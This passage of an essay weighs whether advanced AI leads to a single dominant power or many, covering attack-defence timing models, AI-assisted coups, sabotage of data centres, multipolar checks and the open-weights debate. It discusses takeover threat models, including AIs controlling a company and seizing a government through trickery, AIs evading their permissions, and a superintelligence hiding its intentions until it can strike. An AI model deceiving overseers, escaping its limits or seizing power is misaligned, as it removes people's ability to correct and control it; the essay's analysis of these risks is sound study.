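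Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein used this to put a minimum on the chance of a single winner. In their example, someone expects a lag of months but thinks that attack and defence would each take days. That person might give a 91% chance that the lag exceeds the attack time, and a further 1% chance that it doesn't but that defence is slower than attack. The chance of a single winner is then at least 92%. In the remaining 8% of cases, the result depends on the exact lengths of time.

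Whether the measured lead of up to six months is long or short therefore depends on what an attack involves. If an AI could disable its rivals in a week by hacking them, six months is more than enough. If it first had to build an army of robots, which might take two years, the follower would be safe as long as it could prepare its defence in the remaining eighteen months. A slow takeoff also helps in a way the model leaves out, because governments and companies would have years to strengthen their defences before either AI was ready. The older view therefore survives in a weaker form that depends on people using that time.

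An attack could also come from within. When Kokotajlo reconsidered his argument, he imagined a company using AI to help it take over the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, rather than by fighting the American army. He usually supposed that the company's own AIs already controlled it. The world economy could then look as divided as before even though a single actor made all the decisions.

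AI could make an ordinary seizure of power easier too. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs thousands of soldiers and officials to obey him, and many may refuse. If AIs operated the weapons and ran the ministries, whoever controlled the AIs would need far fewer willing people. Having several equally strong countries would not prevent this, because it could happen inside any of them.

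States that fall behind can still interfere with the leader. They might threaten to attack its data centres or sabotage them, as the United States and Israel are widely believed to have sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges with a computer virus. In the model, sabotage lengthens the time the leader needs to prepare, and a state can use it without having advanced AI of its own. It works best against projects that need large buildings and a great deal of electricity, and less well against software that a company can copy to another site. A government that wrongly believed a rival was about to win might also start a war, as Hanson feared in 2008.

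### The case for many AIs

The arguments for a multipolar world have become more detailed since OpenAI's founders made theirs. One is that if two AIs of about equal strength were in conflict, people who could defeat neither might still decide which one won by helping it. AIs of unrelated designs could also check each other's work. If one company's AI says a plan is safe, a competitor's AI has less reason to help it lie.

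Other proposals address the multipolar traps that Alexander described in 2014. AIs acting for individual people could constantly search for deals that suit both sides and negotiate them at almost no cost. If two AIs can read each other's code, each may be able to verify that the other will keep a promise, something the governments at Reykjavík could not do. Alexander's fish farmers could then agree to use filters without a government forcing them.

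Security engineers already protect some computers by dividing them into parts that can do little harm alone. The seL4 microkernel, a small core for operating systems, lets each component reach only the memory and devices it has explicit permission to use. Autonomous vehicles protected by seL4 withstood attacks in an American military research programme. A society of AIs with similarly narrow permissions might survive the failure of several members. But someone has to set the permissions and keep every AI from getting around them, which comes close to the common authority that Bostrom wanted.

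These ideas offer better answers to competition than the founders had in 2015. They offer less for the case where one AI gains a decisive advantage, since that AI could break its promises and ignore its permissions. They also depend on the AIs being different from one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hoped that a few AIs out of fifty would side with people, which assumed that each AI's chance of doing so was independent of the others'. Hanson correctly predicted that AI designs would converge, and this counts against that assumption, because laboratories that train similar transformers on similar text may give their AIs similar faults.

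### Alexander's second look at openness

In 2015, Alexander objected to open AI chiefly because he expected a hard takeoff. By 2026, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, had signed a letter supporting open-weights AI, while some in the Trump administration distrusted it because China makes the best open models. Alexander described himself as neutral, and his argument no longer depends on a hard takeoff.

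In a footnote, he explained that he and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan before they knew how much computing power and training would matter. They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model could run a leading laboratory. Now, he wrote, people can use such a model but can't improve on it. That is a little too strong, since he also says that anyone can retrain an open model to hack computers. But removing a model's safeguards costs far less than building a better model, which is what Dr. Amoral would have needed to do.

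His case for waiting assumes gradual change. He argued that AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that governments will panic and ban dangerous models after the first small disaster. He admitted that AI might improve so fast that nobody attempts an attack in between. He was less willing to wait in the case of a superintelligence, because he expected it to hide its intentions until it could strike successfully, leaving no small disaster to learn from. For that danger he kept one part of his 2015 view, that people must prepare in advance.

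Astral Codex Ten also treats the six-month gap as protection. If the closed models are on people's side, they will have six months to warn of what the open ones can do and prepare for it. Alexander conceded that nobody yet knows how to ensure that the closed models are on people's side. The gap also limits how far open models could provide the balance of power that Altman described in 2015. If capability doubles once a year, the best open model has about 70% of the leader's capability and could help to restrain it, but if capability doubles every two weeks, the open model has about one eight-thousandth.
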